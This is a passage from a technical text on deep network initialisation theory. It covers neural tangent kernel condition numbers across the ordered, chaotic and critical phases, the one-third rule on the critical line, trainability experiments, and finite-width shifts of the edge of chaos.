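If h = 1/ℓ, the bumps narrow as ℓ grows. The off-diagonal entries, exp(−ℓ‖x − x′‖²), approach zero, so the matrix approaches the identity and its condition number approaches 1. A new input lies outside every bump, so its prediction is zero. The NTK behaves like the wide bumps in the ordered phase and like the narrow bumps in the chaotic phase.

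### The ordered phase: slow training

When χ₁ < 1, the diagonal entry is a geometric series, q*(1 + χ₁ + χ₁² + …), and tends to

p* = q*/(1 − χ₁).

For the ordered sine network, p* = 0.353/0.253 = 1.39, or about four times q*. Since all correlations tend to 1, the off-diagonal entries also tend to p*. The limiting matrix is p* times a matrix of ones, and its only nonzero eigenvalue is mp*.

The other eigenvalues equal p − r, and they vanish slightly more slowly than χ₁^ℓ. Consider the part of p − r that arises in layer j. It is proportional to the decorrelation there, which has shrunk to about χ₁^j. The remaining ℓ − j layers multiply it by χ₁^(ℓ−j). The product is χ₁^ℓ whatever j is, and there are ℓ such contributions, so

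λ_bulk ∝ ℓ χ₁^ℓ and κ ∝ m χ₁^(−ℓ)/ℓ.

Xiao and colleagues confirmed the extra factor 1/ℓ by computing exact kernels for random inputs.

Training time grows with κ. At half the largest stable learning rate, the ten-layer network in the table needs about 680 steps to reduce its slowest-decaying errors a thousandfold, and the 50-layer network needs about 17 million.

The mean predictor does not vanish as depth grows because it is a ratio. Both r′ − r and p − r shrink as ℓχ₁^ℓ, so the factor cancels, just as 2^(−ℓ) did for the wide bumps. In the example, the prediction tends to 0.783, while a purely linear model gives 0.80, so the limiting predictor at this setting is close to linear regression.

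Xiao and colleagues conclude that ordered networks can generalise at any depth if they can be trained. This condition matters because the limit describes a network after unlimited training in exact arithmetic. After 1,000 steps, the 50-layer network's outputs have moved only about 0.04 per cent of the way towards the centred labels, and its test prediction has moved by the same fraction.

### The chaotic phase: memorisation

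When χ₁ > 1, the diagonal entry p_ℓ = q*(χ₁^ℓ − 1)/(χ₁ − 1) grows exponentially. Two different inputs end at a correlation c* < 1, where the slope M′(c*) is below 1, so their NTK entry stays finite and tends to

r* = c*q*/(1 − M′(c*)).

At (2, 0) this limit is zero, because c* = 0. Dividing the kernel matrix by p_ℓ gives the identity in the limit, and κ tends to 1.

Such a network fits its training set easily. All errors shrink at the same rate, whatever pattern the labels form, and correcting one output barely affects the others. For the same reason it learns nothing about new inputs. The differences between off-diagonal entries shrink as ℓM′(c*)^ℓ while the diagonal grows as χ₁^ℓ, so for centred labels the prediction falls as

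ℓ (M′(c*)/χ₁)^ℓ.

In the sine network the bracket is 0.902/1.203 = 0.749, which corresponds to a depth scale of about 3.5 layers, much shorter than the 9.6 layers over which the correlations converge. Gradient descent on all layers therefore generalises worse here than Bayesian inference with the NNGP kernel. At 50 layers, gradient descent predicts 0.00002 for the same test input, while Bayesian inference predicts about 0.011. The difference comes from the early layers, whose gradients are the largest and the least similar between inputs.

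The mean predictor also leaves out the random function that an individual network computes before training. At (2, 0) this initial output has a standard deviation of 0.89. Training removes the initial output at the training inputs but hardly changes it elsewhere, so a single 50-layer network's output at a new input is essentially the same random number as before training.

### The critical line and the one-third rule

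On the critical line χ₁ = 1, so each layer adds q* to the diagonal and p_ℓ = ℓq*. The off-diagonal entry also grows linearly, but more slowly. The decorrelation ε = 1 − c approaches 1/(βℓ), and expanding the slope of the correlation map around c = 1 gives M′(c) ≈ 1 − 2βε. The compression rate β cancels:

M′(c_ℓ) ≈ 1 − 2/ℓ.

Since c is close to 1 by then, the recursion becomes

r_(ℓ+1) ≈ q* + (1 − 2/ℓ) r_ℓ.

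Substituting r_ℓ = aℓq* into the equation gives aℓq* + aq* on the left and q* + aℓq* − 2aq* on the right, so a = 1 − 2a and a = ⅓. The off-diagonal entries therefore approach one third of the diagonal entries for any smooth activation function and any point on the critical line with q* > 0.

The factor of ⅓ comes from the sum over layers. The product of the slopes from layer j up to layer ℓ is about (j/ℓ)², so a layer near the output contributes almost as much to an off-diagonal entry as to a diagonal one, a layer halfway up contributes a quarter as much, and the first layers contribute almost nothing to the off-diagonal entry. The average of (j/ℓ)² over all layers is ⅓.

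The eigenvalues follow:

λ_max ≈ (m + 2)ℓq*/3, λ_bulk ≈ 2ℓq*/3 and κ → (m + 2)/2.

For ReLU at σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0, the slope is twice the probability that both pre-activations are positive. For inputs at angle θ, the slope is therefore 1 − θ/π. The angle approaches 3π/ℓ, so the slope approaches 1 − 3/ℓ. The same trial solution gives a = 1 − 3a, so a = ¼ and the condition number tends to (m + 3)/3.

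| Training inputs m | Smooth activation, (m + 2)/2 | ReLU, (m + 3)/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 501 | 334 |

These limits depend on the size of the training set but not on depth, so a critical network of any depth should be trainable. With 1,000 training inputs, reducing the errors that shrink most slowly by a factor of 1,000 takes about 3,500 steps for a smooth activation function and about 2,300 for ReLU.

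ReLU has a lower NTK condition number than smooth activation functions, even though it merges inputs faster. For the NNGP kernel the order is reversed, with the condition number growing in proportion to ℓ for smooth functions and to ℓ² for ReLU. The NNGP kernel governs training when only the top layer is trained, and that layer receives nearly identical inputs. Training all layers avoids this problem because the inputs are still distinct in the early layers, where the gradients differ from one input to another. In the critical sine network with 1,000 layers and twelve inputs, the condition number is about 1,400 for the NNGP kernel and 7 for the NTK.

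Convergence to these limits can be slow, because compression sets in only after about 1/(βε₀) layers, where ε₀ is the initial decorrelation. At q* = 0.5 this is 17 layers for pairs with correlation 0.5 and 87 layers for pairs with correlation 0.9. If all twelve inputs started at correlation 0.9, the condition number would be 109 with one layer and still about 22 with fifty. Depth improves the conditioning on the critical line because the kernel loses information about which inputs were similar.

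This forgetting shrinks the mean predictor's output. The difference r′ − r between two off-diagonal entries stays bounded while p − r grows in proportion to ℓ, so the prediction falls as 1/ℓ. In the example, it is 0.43 at 50 layers and 0.036 at 1,000.

A classifier uses only the sign of such a prediction, but a small value still matters because the initial random function again leaves a remainder in the trained network's output. The standard deviation of this remainder at the test input is about 0.23 at 50 layers and 0.12 at 1,000. The mean therefore exceeds the random part at 50 layers, but at 1,000 it is too small to distinguish from the random part unless one averages the outputs of many networks.

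Xiao and colleagues regard 1/ℓ decay as slow on the scale of real networks and use it to explain why critical convolutional networks with thousands of layers still generalised. The rate is consistent with those experiments, although the networks were far from the infinite-width limit that the calculation assumes.

### Learning rates

The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate to 2/λ_max, so the three settings need different rates. With the twelve inputs of the example, the limits are:

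| Setting | 10 layers | 50 layers | Scaling with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordered | 0.14 | 0.12 | constant |
| critical | 0.069 | 0.016 | 1/ℓ |
| chaotic | 0.047 | 0.00005 | χ₁^(−ℓ) |

In the ordered phase, a learning rate tuned on a shallow network can stay the same as layers are added. On the critical line, it must be reduced in inverse proportion to depth, and in the chaotic phase, adding layers without changing it will make training diverge. These rates assume the NTK parameterisation. The standard parameterisation changes how they depend on width but not how they scale with depth.

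### Is a critical kernel still trivial?

Two other groups reached similar results in 2019 and drew less favourable conclusions about the critical line. In *Order and Chaos*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2019) studied the normalised NTK, Θ(x, x′)/√(Θ(x, x)Θ(x′, x′)), which equals r/p in the notation above. They proved that it tends to 1 for all pairs of inputs in the ordered phase, with an error of at most order Lχ₁^L, and to 0 for distinct, non-opposite inputs in the chaotic phase, also exponentially fast.

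Their theorem for ReLU covers networks with biases, in which the weight variance is slightly below 2 so that the signal keeps a constant size. Such networks are always ordered, but the bound on the error is of order χ₁^(L/2), so it takes twice as many layers to shrink by the same factor. The decay is slower because ReLU's kink makes the slope M′(c) fall below χ₁ in proportion to the angle between the inputs, which is proportional to √ε. Jacot and colleagues suggest that ReLU may owe part of its success to this slower decay.

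They also point out that the critical NTK has a large constant component. In a six-layer ReLU network with χ₁ = 0.99, the normalised NTK exceeded 0.2 for every pair of points on a circle, including opposite ones, which is consistent with the limit of one quarter. A constant component makes λ_max grow with the size of the training set, so they recommend moving such networks slightly into the chaotic phase. This speeds up training but narrows the kernel, and the table of the sine networks shows how quickly the narrowing increases with depth.

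Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, divide the critical NTK by the depth L and prove that the result converges to a limiting kernel. This kernel has one value for identical inputs of a given length and a fixed fraction of that value for different inputs. They do not specify the fraction, which is the one third or one quarter derived above. They call the kernel trivial because it only distinguishes identical inputs from different ones. Off-diagonal entries converge at the rate log(L)/L, whereas convergence is exponential away from the critical line, so in their account criticality delays the loss of information but does not prevent it.

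For the other two phases, they prove that the kernel's off-diagonal entries, which correspond to pairs of different inputs, converge exponentially to a constant. This doesn't support their inference that the whole kernel matrix becomes nearly constant, which would make training impossible in both phases. In the chaotic phase the diagonal diverges, so the matrix is well conditioned and the network can be trained but fails on new inputs.

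Hayou and colleagues trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits and compared them with the linear approximation that the NTK describes. With 30 layers and a critical initialisation, both learned to classify test images. With 300 layers, the linear approximation did no better than guessing, while ordinary stochastic gradient descent still succeeded. A finite condition number is therefore not enough to make a deep kernel useful.

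### The zero-signal critical point keeps its information

All these results for smooth functions assume that the steady signal q* is positive. Combette and colleagues analysed the remaining point of the critical line, σ_w² = 1/φ₁² and σ_b² = 0, where the signal itself fades as 1/(Aℓ). For activation functions with φ₂ = 0, such as sine and tanh, the NTK there tends to

Θ(x, x′) → c_∞(x, x′)/(Aσ_w²),

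where c_∞ is the correlation between the two inputs at infinite depth. This correlation still depends on the inputs, so the NTK does too.

The sum over layers again shows why. At this point (σ_w = 1 for sine and tanh), all layers contribute equally to learning, about 1/(AL) each for a single input. For two inputs, the covariance multiplies each contribution by c_∞, so the L contributions add up to c_∞/A. For sine, A = 1. If the input variance is also 1, the diagonal entry is exactly 1 at every depth, because the recursion is p_(ℓ+1) = E[sin² u] + E[cos² u] p_ℓ and the two averages sum to 1.

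In the example with twelve inputs, correlations of 0.5 and 0.9 become 0.414 and 0.855 at infinite depth. The condition number is then (1 + 11 × 0.414)/(1 − 0.414) ≈ 9.5 and the test prediction is 0.441/0.586 ≈ 0.75. The largest stable learning rate also stays finite. Good conditioning does not lead to poor generalisation at this point of the critical line, although Xiao and colleagues had suggested that it seems necessarily to do so in deep networks.

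The limits differ because the layers affect gradients differently in the two cases. At any fixed q* > 0, every layer is equally nonlinear, so the slopes for a pair of inputs stay smaller than those for a single input. The gap is 2/ℓ at layer ℓ, and its sum over layers diverges, which produces the universal factor (j/ℓ)². At the zero-signal point, the layers become more linear with depth. The slopes for a pair and for a single input then differ only by a term of order 1/ℓ², whose sum is finite, so the products of these slopes across layers stay in a fixed ratio.

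In a network of finite depth, the behaviour changes gradually from one to the other. In a sine network with q* = 0.1, pairs of inputs with correlation 0.5 start to compress after about 400 layers. With 40 layers, the off-diagonal kernel entries for these pairs are still about 0.48 of the diagonal, close to the input correlation and far from one third. The universal kernel appears only if depth goes to infinity while q* stays fixed.

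Near-linearity also limits what a network with the surviving kernel can learn. For inputs of moderate size, c_∞ is close to the original correlation, so gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the training data vary most, much as linear regression would. Combette and colleagues use this to reinterpret spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn low frequencies before high ones. If a first layer encodes one-dimensional inputs as random sine waves with frequencies centred on zero, the leading directions of the encoded data correspond to low frequencies. Centring the frequencies on another value μ makes the network learn frequencies near μ first. The bias in this regime therefore comes from how the data are encoded rather than from a fixed tendency of the network.

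### Biases and output dimension at the zero-signal point

The limit also depends on the biases. Combette and colleagues remove them in their NTK experiments. In their parameterisation, biases that start at zero but remain trainable would contribute the product of the slopes alone, about ℓ/L for layer ℓ. These terms sum to roughly L/2 for every pair of inputs and would far outweigh the correlation in a deep network. The problem does not arise in the NTK parameterisation, and in ordinary software it is small if the network is much wider than it is deep.

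Combette and colleagues tested the proportionality by computing the NTK of sine and tanh networks with 128 layers, 256 neurons per layer and orthogonal weights. When they plotted the NTK entries against the final correlations, the points followed lines with the predicted slopes, 1 for sine and ½ for tanh.

If the network has several outputs, the NTK entry for a pair of inputs is itself a matrix, with one row and column per output. Ideally this matrix is a multiple of the identity, so that all outputs learn at the same speed. With Gaussian weights, the eigenvalues of the matrix spread by about √(n_out L/N), where n_out is the number of outputs. With orthogonal weights, the spread is about √(n_out/(NL)), which shrinks with depth. Measurements on sine networks with 1,024 layers of 1,024 neurons agreed with both rates, except that the Gaussian networks deviated once depth approached width.

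### Convolutions and average pooling

The NTK of a convolutional network has one entry for each pairing of a position in one image with a position in another, or d² entries for two images with d positions each. Xiao and colleagues showed that its spatially varying components fade with depth, as those of the NNGP kernel do. The uniform component remains, and every position then behaves like an input to a fully connected network.

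The resulting kernel depends on the readout. A flattening readout gives each position its own output weights. It uses only the entries that compare a position with the same position in the other image, so the kernel matches that of a fully connected network. This explains why deep critical convolutional networks with spread-out kernels did only marginally better than fully connected ones.

Global average pooling first averages the activations over all positions, and the kernel then averages over all d² pairs. For two different images, every pair of positions contributes r. For an image with itself, d of the pairs match a position with itself and contribute p, while the others compare different positions and contribute r. The diagonal entry is therefore

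r + (p − r)/d.

Pooling divides λ_bulk by d and does not change the off-diagonal entries. On the critical line, the condition number becomes (md + 2)/2. For twelve images with 6 × 6 positions, this is 217, compared with 7 for a flattening readout. Xiao and colleagues computed exact kernels for this case and found the predicted values.

The same division by d makes test predictions d times larger at great depth, both on the critical line and in the chaotic phase. Off the critical line, a constant factor has the same effect as changing the depth by a fixed number of layers. With 36 positions and the sine settings of the table, pooling means that predictions in a chaotic network stay above a given size for about 12 more layers, and that an ordered network reaches a given condition number about 12 layers sooner.

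## Training and test accuracy on and off the critical line

The infinite-width formulas predict that very deep networks train too slowly in the ordered phase and fail to generalise in the chaotic phase. Slow training lowers accuracy on the training images after a fixed number of steps, but the failure to generalise can be detected only on test images. The first experiments on the phase diagram measured training accuracy, and for several years researchers believed that deep networks were untrainable on both sides of the critical line.

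### How deep a tanh network can train

Schoenholz and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers on MNIST handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. They fixed the bias variance at 0.05 and varied the weight variance from 1 to 4, a range that crosses the critical line at about 1.76. For every combination of depth and weight variance, they recorded the training accuracy after a set number of steps.

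Networks trained if their depth was less than about six times the depth scale ξ. Over six depth scales, information about the correlation between two inputs shrinks by a factor of e⁶ ≈ 400. Schoenholz and colleagues had no explanation for why the limit was six. With this limit, an ordered network with 300 layers needs χ₁ of at least 0.98, while one with ten layers can train with χ₁ as low as 0.55.

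Schoenholz and colleagues took the first of these measurements after only 200 steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), so it tests training speed. They took others after 14,000 steps on the digits, 2,000 steps on CIFAR-10, and 300 steps with RMSProp, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient. They report that the boundary did not obviously depend on the data set, the optimiser or the length of training, and they call it universal.

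The constant-kernel theory instead predicts that the boundary moves slowly deeper as training time increases. In the ordered phase, the number of steps a network needs grows as e^(L/ξ)/L, so training 70 times as long should move the boundary from six depth scales to almost eleven. Far from the critical line, where ξ is only a few layers, this shift is perhaps 20 layers and could easily be missed on a plot that extends to 300. The factor of six is therefore best treated as a rule of thumb for ordinary training times.

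The networks that trained well reached full accuracy on their training sets and test accuracies of 98 per cent on the digits and 55 per cent on CIFAR-10. Schoenholz and colleagues neither tried to optimise these figures nor mapped test accuracy across the phase diagram. Bukva and colleagues repeated the experiment on the digits with networks 784 neurons wide and found the same pattern. Even at the critical point, their networks learned efficiently only up to about 270 layers, and accuracy fell beyond that depth.

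### Chaotic networks that memorise

Xiao and colleagues measured the training and test accuracy of convolutional networks with a flattening readout. They trained the networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, at 20 weight variances and 20 depths, using SGD with batches of 256. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network reached perfect training accuracy but scored about 10 per cent on test images, no better than guessing among ten classes. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell with depth, but the networks that did train also generalised.

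In the ordered phase, training failed at depths proportional to −1/ln χ₁. In the chaotic phase, generalisation failed at depths proportional to −1/ln(M′(c*)/χ₁), the depth scale over which the mean predictor decays.

Chaotic networks probably failed to train in the earlier experiment because the learning rate was too high. Schoenholz and colleagues chose their rates by grid search but used the same rate at every weight variance. For SGD, this was 10⁻³ up to about 200 layers and 10⁻⁴ beyond. In the chaotic phase, the largest stable rate falls with depth L as χ₁^(−L). With χ₁ = 1.1 and 300 layers, this is a factor of about 10¹², so even the smallest rate in their search, 10⁻⁶, would have been far too large. Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by setting each network's learning rate to a tenth of its theoretical limit. The earlier conclusion still applies if one varies the initialisation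 without changing the learning rate.

In a separate experiment, Xiao and colleagues tested the theoretical limit on the learning rate, 2/λ_max. They trained ten-layer fully connected networks at many weight variances and expressed each learning rate as a multiple of that limit. They report that training broke down once the multiple exceeded 2. By their definition it should break down at 1, which leaves a factor of 2 unexplained. The result still supports the scaling, because the multiple at which training failed stayed the same while λ_max varied over a wide range.

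They also tested fully connected networks at 400 combinations of weight variance and depth, using 16,000 training images, and present the results as further support for the theory. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, a separate study from 2020, found the same asymmetry between the phases. In its experiments with ReLU and tanh networks of finite width, training failed at much shallower depths in the ordered phase than in the chaotic one. Most ordered networks with 20 layers could not reach a low training loss.

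### Why both phases had seemed untrainable

The NNGP kernel does not describe gradient descent, and there was no corresponding theory that did until the NTK appeared in 2018. Before then, as Xiao and colleagues recount, researchers supposed that a network becomes untrainable once the NNGP kernel is close enough to its limit at infinite depth, where it no longer depends on the data. The kernel approaches such a limit exponentially fast in both phases.

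There was already one piece of contrary evidence. According to Xiao and colleagues, the deep tanh networks that Philipp, Song and Carbonell (2017) trained in *The exploding gradient problem demystified* could fit their data after the kernel had reached its limit, but did not generalise. Philipp and colleagues focus on training error and leave generalisation aside. They mainly ask how to tell whether large gradients make training difficult at all.

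Philipp and colleagues show that the size of the gradients does not determine whether a network can be trained. In any trainable network, one can rescale the output and parameters of each layer by a constant raised to the power of the layer's position. The derivatives between layers then grow exponentially with depth, but the network makes the same predictions, and it trains exactly as before if one rescales each layer's gradient to match. They therefore propose the gradient scale coefficient, which such rescaling does not change. It compares the relative change in a network's output with the relative change in an earlier layer that causes it.

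In a plain network whose signal has settled at q*, this coefficient grows by a factor of √χ₁ per layer, so chaotic networks have exploding gradients by the stricter definition too. Philipp and colleagues argue that exploding gradients make a very deep network behave like a much shallower one. A chaotic network can still reach perfect training accuracy, because it can memorise its training set without making good use of its depth.

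The claim that signals must "propagate" through a network before it can learn is ambiguous. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) objects that the literature never defines signal propagation and in effect equates it with preserving the correlations between inputs. A chaotic network doesn't preserve these correlations, so its last layer no longer reflects which images resemble each other. But it still assigns different values to different images, which is enough to memorise them.

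### Accuracy of the infinite-width kernels

Finite-width networks differ from the theory in several ways, so a cleaner test is to compute the infinite-width kernels' predictions directly and measure their accuracy on real images. Xiao and colleagues did this with the NTK of convolutional networks, again using 1,000 training images and a 20 × 20 grid. Test accuracy followed the same two depth scales as in the trained networks. In a strip of the ordered phase, flattening gave much higher test accuracy than average pooling, as the theory predicts for depths at which pooling has already made the kernel ill-conditioned.

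A larger computation used 8,000 training images and covered nine bias variances from 0.2 to 1.8, weight variances up to 24 and depths up to 100. Xiao and colleagues report that the predicted depth scales held throughout. In the chaotic phase, the NNGP kernel remained accurate to greater depths than the NTK, as the theory predicts.

These calculations test the large-depth formulas against exact kernels, but they do not test whether kernels describe real networks. The loss of accuracy they show in the ordered phase must come from finite training time or finite precision, because with unlimited training and exact arithmetic an ordered kernel would still make sensible predictions at any depth.

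Lee and colleagues had similarly mapped the test accuracy of Bayesian prediction with the NNGP kernel, using 900 combinations of weight variance (0.1 to 5) and bias variance (0 to 2), for tanh and ReLU and for several depths. Accuracy was highest near the critical line and fell more steeply on either side for deeper kernels. They attribute the loss to numerical precision, since the kernel's remaining dependence on the data eventually becomes too small for the computer to represent. Their calculations added a noise variance of at least 10⁻¹⁰ to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, and e^(−L/ξ) falls to that level after about 23 depth scales.

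Only four of the tanh kernels that Lee and colleagues selected as best on validation data had 50 layers or more. The table gives χ₁ and the depth in units of ξ, calculated from the formulas for the ordered phase.

| Training images | Layers | (σ_w², σ_b²) | χ₁ | Layers divided by ξ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 digits | 100 | (3.14, 0.97) | 0.95 | 5 | 77.4% |
| 200 digits | 100 | (3.99, 2.00) | 0.95 | 5 | 82.8% |
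| 500 digits | 50 | (3.48, 1.86) | 0.88 | 6 | 90.1% |
| 1,000 from CIFAR-10 | 50 | (2.97, 0.97) | 0.92 | 4 | 37.0% |

All four lie on the ordered side of the line, although for most of them the grid contained settings closer to it. At a weight variance of 2.97, for instance, the critical bias variance is about 0.6, but the selected value was 0.97. Four cases are few, and the differences in accuracy between neighbouring settings may be small. Still, these cases fit the finding that ordered kernels generalise well as long as the computation can resolve them, and they suggest that the optimum lies near the critical line rather than on it.

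### Different points on the same line

Bukva and colleagues tested whether 100-layer tanh networks train equally well everywhere on the critical line, as they would if only χ₁ = 1 mattered. They moved along the line towards larger variances, where more neurons saturate near ±1, and measured accuracy after 30 and 100 passes through the data.

As the weight variance increased, accuracy on the digits stayed high at first and then fell sharply. With a learning rate of 10⁻³, the drop began at a weight variance of about 2.5, not far beyond the point (2.00, 0.104) where the outputs of the tanh neurons are spread most evenly. With smaller learning rates, it began at higher weight variances, in some cases up to ten times the value at that point. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the decline was more gradual. Away from the critical line, 300-layer networks learned poorly everywhere, so saturation made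 no visible difference.

Bukva and colleagues conclude that criticality is necessary but not sufficient for optimal trainability. They compare accuracies after a fixed amount of training, so their evidence concerns how fast networks learn, and they allow that the differences might disappear if training went on indefinitely. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of saturation, because further along the critical line each layer compresses the inputs more strongly and spreads the singular values of the Jacobian more widely, either of which could slow learning.

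Results with Swish, which does not saturate for large positive inputs, give the saturation account some support. Networks with 40 layers reached similar accuracies on the digits at 21 points along the critical line for Swish. However, the test covered only weight variances from about 1.97 to 3.4, and Bukva and colleagues lowered the learning rate for two of the points.

Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau instead compared activation functions at critical initialisations. They argue for smooth functions over ReLU in deep networks, which likewise implies that two networks with χ₁ = 1 can learn at different speeds. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) supports the zero-signal end of the line and reports that networks on the edge of chaos can train poorly if the bias variance is not negligible. In that account, activity reaches unlimited depth only at (1, 0), and only for small inputs.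 The region of good learning follows a line of strongest response that starts from this point and does not coincide with the whole edge of chaos.

Starting close to the critical line appears to be necessary for a very deep plain network that has to learn in a reasonable time and also generalise. But chaotic networks can fit their training sets with a suitable learning rate, and ordered networks can do so if they are only a few depth scales deep.

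### How much depth these tasks need

Most of this evidence comes from plain networks, without normalisation or residual connections, trained on small images. Leaving these out makes the theory testable, because normalisation changes the size of the signals that the initial variances are supposed to control. It also means the deep networks in these experiments were rarely the best for the task.

Lee and colleagues searched over the depth, width, learning rate and initial variances of trained networks, and ran a similar search for kernels. The best networks had between one and five hidden layers, with weight variances from 0.02 to 5.6. At such depths the initialisation hardly restricts training. With enough data, the best kernels were also shallow. The best NNGP kernel had one hidden layer when trained on 50,000 digits and three when trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. Even the critical convolutional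 network with 10,000 layers scored lower on CIFAR-10 than one with 50 layers.

Test accuracy is also less informative when the training set is small. With 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, the best fully connected kernel of Lee and colleagues reached 37 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for chance. Success and failure in such an experiment therefore differ by roughly 27 percentage points, which is enough to show that a chaotic network has learned nothing useful but too small a range to rank initialisations that are close together.

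All these comparisons depend on how the learning rate is chosen. Using the same rate for every network penalises the setting with the largest NTK eigenvalue, while scaling the rate to each network's theoretical limit hides the practical inconvenience that some networks need a very small rate. Tuning the rate separately for each initialisation is fairer than either if the aim is to compare what a careful user could achieve.

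### Criticality measured after training

Recent studies on larger data sets instead examine whether a network is close to critical after training. *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training* (2021), a forerunner of these studies, found in experiments that the strength of regularisation, a penalty that restrains the parameters during training, determined whether a network stayed at the edge of chaos. The strength that kept it there gave the best generalisation.

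Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, examined 80 image classifiers that others had trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The models included convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers. They measured criticality in two ways. The first was the ratio of the average activity at the output to that at the input. The second was a Lyapunov exponent, for which they took the logarithm of the largest singular value of the input-output Jacobian and divided it by the number of layers.

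Every model was supercritical, meaning that its Lyapunov exponent was positive, and models with exponents closer to zero were more accurate. In a statistical model of accuracy, the two measures of criticality explained 32 to 50 per cent of the variance, while the number of parameters and modules explained 7 to 20 per cent. Vock and Meisel also compared versions of the same architectures trained with older and newer procedures. The newer procedure raised accuracy by a median of 2.8 percentage points and moved most models closer to criticality.

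None of these comparisons tests the initialisation, because the models started from various random weights and most of the measured quantity reflects training. The comparisons are also correlational, because newer models differ from older ones in many ways. Any change that makes a network's outputs smaller lowers both measures, whatever its effect on accuracy.

Their definition of criticality also differs from χ₁ = 1 because it uses the largest singular value instead of the mean squared singular value. A 100-layer linear network with Gaussian weights and χ₁ = 1 has a largest singular value of about 16.5. Its Lyapunov exponent is therefore ln(16.5)/100 ≈ 0.03, so it would count as slightly supercritical under their definition.

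To test for a causal effect, Vock and Meisel added a penalty to the loss that pulls the exponent towards a chosen value. On handwritten digits, ordinary training made the networks supercritical whichever of four initialisations they started from, while the penalty held the exponent near zero and improved test accuracy. Accuracy was highest at an exponent of zero with a moderately strong penalty. The penalty also helped when networks learned 2,000 two-class ImageNet tasks in succession, where networks trained without it gradually lost the ability to learn new tasks.

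A later experiment by Vock and Meisel (2026) complicates this. In *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, they trained plain tanh networks with nine hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on the digits. After each SGD step, a local rule weakened some incoming weights of neurons that responded strongly to changes in input and strengthened those of neurons that responded weakly. SGD alone again drove the networks into the supercritical regime, and the rule kept them critical when it was strong enough. But SGD alone gave the highest test accuracy, and accuracy fell as the rule became stronger.

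The rule does not depend on the task, and its weight updates partly opposed those of SGD. The loss of accuracy may therefore come from this interference rather than from criticality itself. Even so, the best networks in the 2026 experiment were those that training had moved furthest from the critical state, so criticality can be useful at the start of training without being worth preserving.

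## Where the boundary lies at finite width

The condition χ₁ = 1 assumes that every layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs by exactly χ₁, which holds only at infinite width. In a layer of N neurons the factor is an average over N random terms, so it varies from layer to layer by a relative amount of order 1/√N. These variations do not cancel over many layers, because the factors multiply.

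Caesar illustrates this with a layer that multiplies the squared distance by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. The mean factor is 1, so the average over many networks stays constant at every depth. In a typical network, however, the two factors occur about equally often, and each pair multiplies the squared distance by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. After 100 layers, the squared distance has fallen to 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 of its initial value. The average stays constant because the squared distance grows in a few networks, for instance 4.5-fold in one where 60 of the 100 factors are 1.1.

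Most networks on the infinite-width critical line therefore behave as if they were in the ordered phase. To keep the distance constant in a typical network, χ₁ has to be slightly above 1, which requires larger weights.

### Calculations and simulations that disagreed

According to Caesar, Grosvenor and Jefferson's *The edge of chaos* (2022) and Terin's *Gauge-covariant stochastic neural fields* (2026) both found no shift in the critical point at order 1/N. Both start from the infinitely wide network and add corrections in powers of depth divided by width. Grosvenor and Jefferson warn that their theory breaks down at the critical point itself, and Terin warns that higher-order corrections might move the point.

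Simulations suggest that the boundary moves at finite width. Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, followed tiny perturbations through tanh networks with 100,000 layers and measured the perturbations' average exponential growth rate per layer, the Lyapunov exponent. In the narrowest networks, the exponent was negative at every weight variance they tried, so nearby inputs always merged. In wide networks, it became positive very close to the infinite-width critical point, σ_w² = 1.95 at their bias variance of 0.09. The paper's scaling laws fitted convolutional networks with ten channels best at a slightly larger critical value, about 1.98.

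Caesar lists two more studies that found the transition at a larger weight variance: *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* and the 2025 paper by Vock and Meisel. *Revisiting Deep Information Propagation* (D'Inverno, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the boundary changes in narrow networks, but does not report a shift in a particular direction.

### The distance as a random walk

Taking logarithms turns the product of random factors into a sum. Let D be the squared distance per neuron between two nearby inputs. One layer changes ln D by

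s = ln σ_w² + ln[(1/N) Σ_j w_j], with w_j = φ′(z_j)² η_j²,

where η_j is the difference between the two pre-activations of neuron j, scaled to variance 1. Over many layers ln D performs a random walk, and the mean step is its drift. The drift determines the typical distance, e^(E[ln D]), which is close to the median over networks.

The main finite-width term follows from the mean and variance of w_j. Treat η_j as independent of z_j. Then w_j has mean E[φ′²], and since E[η⁴] = 3 for a standard normal variable, its mean square is 3E[φ′⁴]. Write the average over neurons as E[φ′²](1 + e), where e has mean zero and variance (3E[φ′⁴]/E[φ′²]² − 1)/N. For small e, ln(1 + e) ≈ e − e²/2, so the fluctuation lowers the mean of the logarithm by half its variance. The drift is therefore

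ln χ₁ + a₁/N, with a₁ ≈ −½(3E[φ′⁴]/E[φ′²]² − 1) = −(1 + 3b/2).

Here b is the relative variance of the squared slopes, which also spreads the singular values of the Jacobian. A linear network has b = 0 and a₁ = −1, while a ReLU network has b = 1 and a₁ = −2.5. For tanh with a bias variance of 0.05, the infinite-width critical point is at σ_w² = 1.76 and q* = 0.57. At that point b is about 0.34, and the formula gives a₁ = −1.51.

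Two smaller effects bring the tanh value to −1.68. The size of the signal fluctuates around q*, and the difference between the inputs becomes partly aligned with the signal. Along the tanh line, a₁ changes from about −1.0 at small q* to −2.05 at q* = 1.

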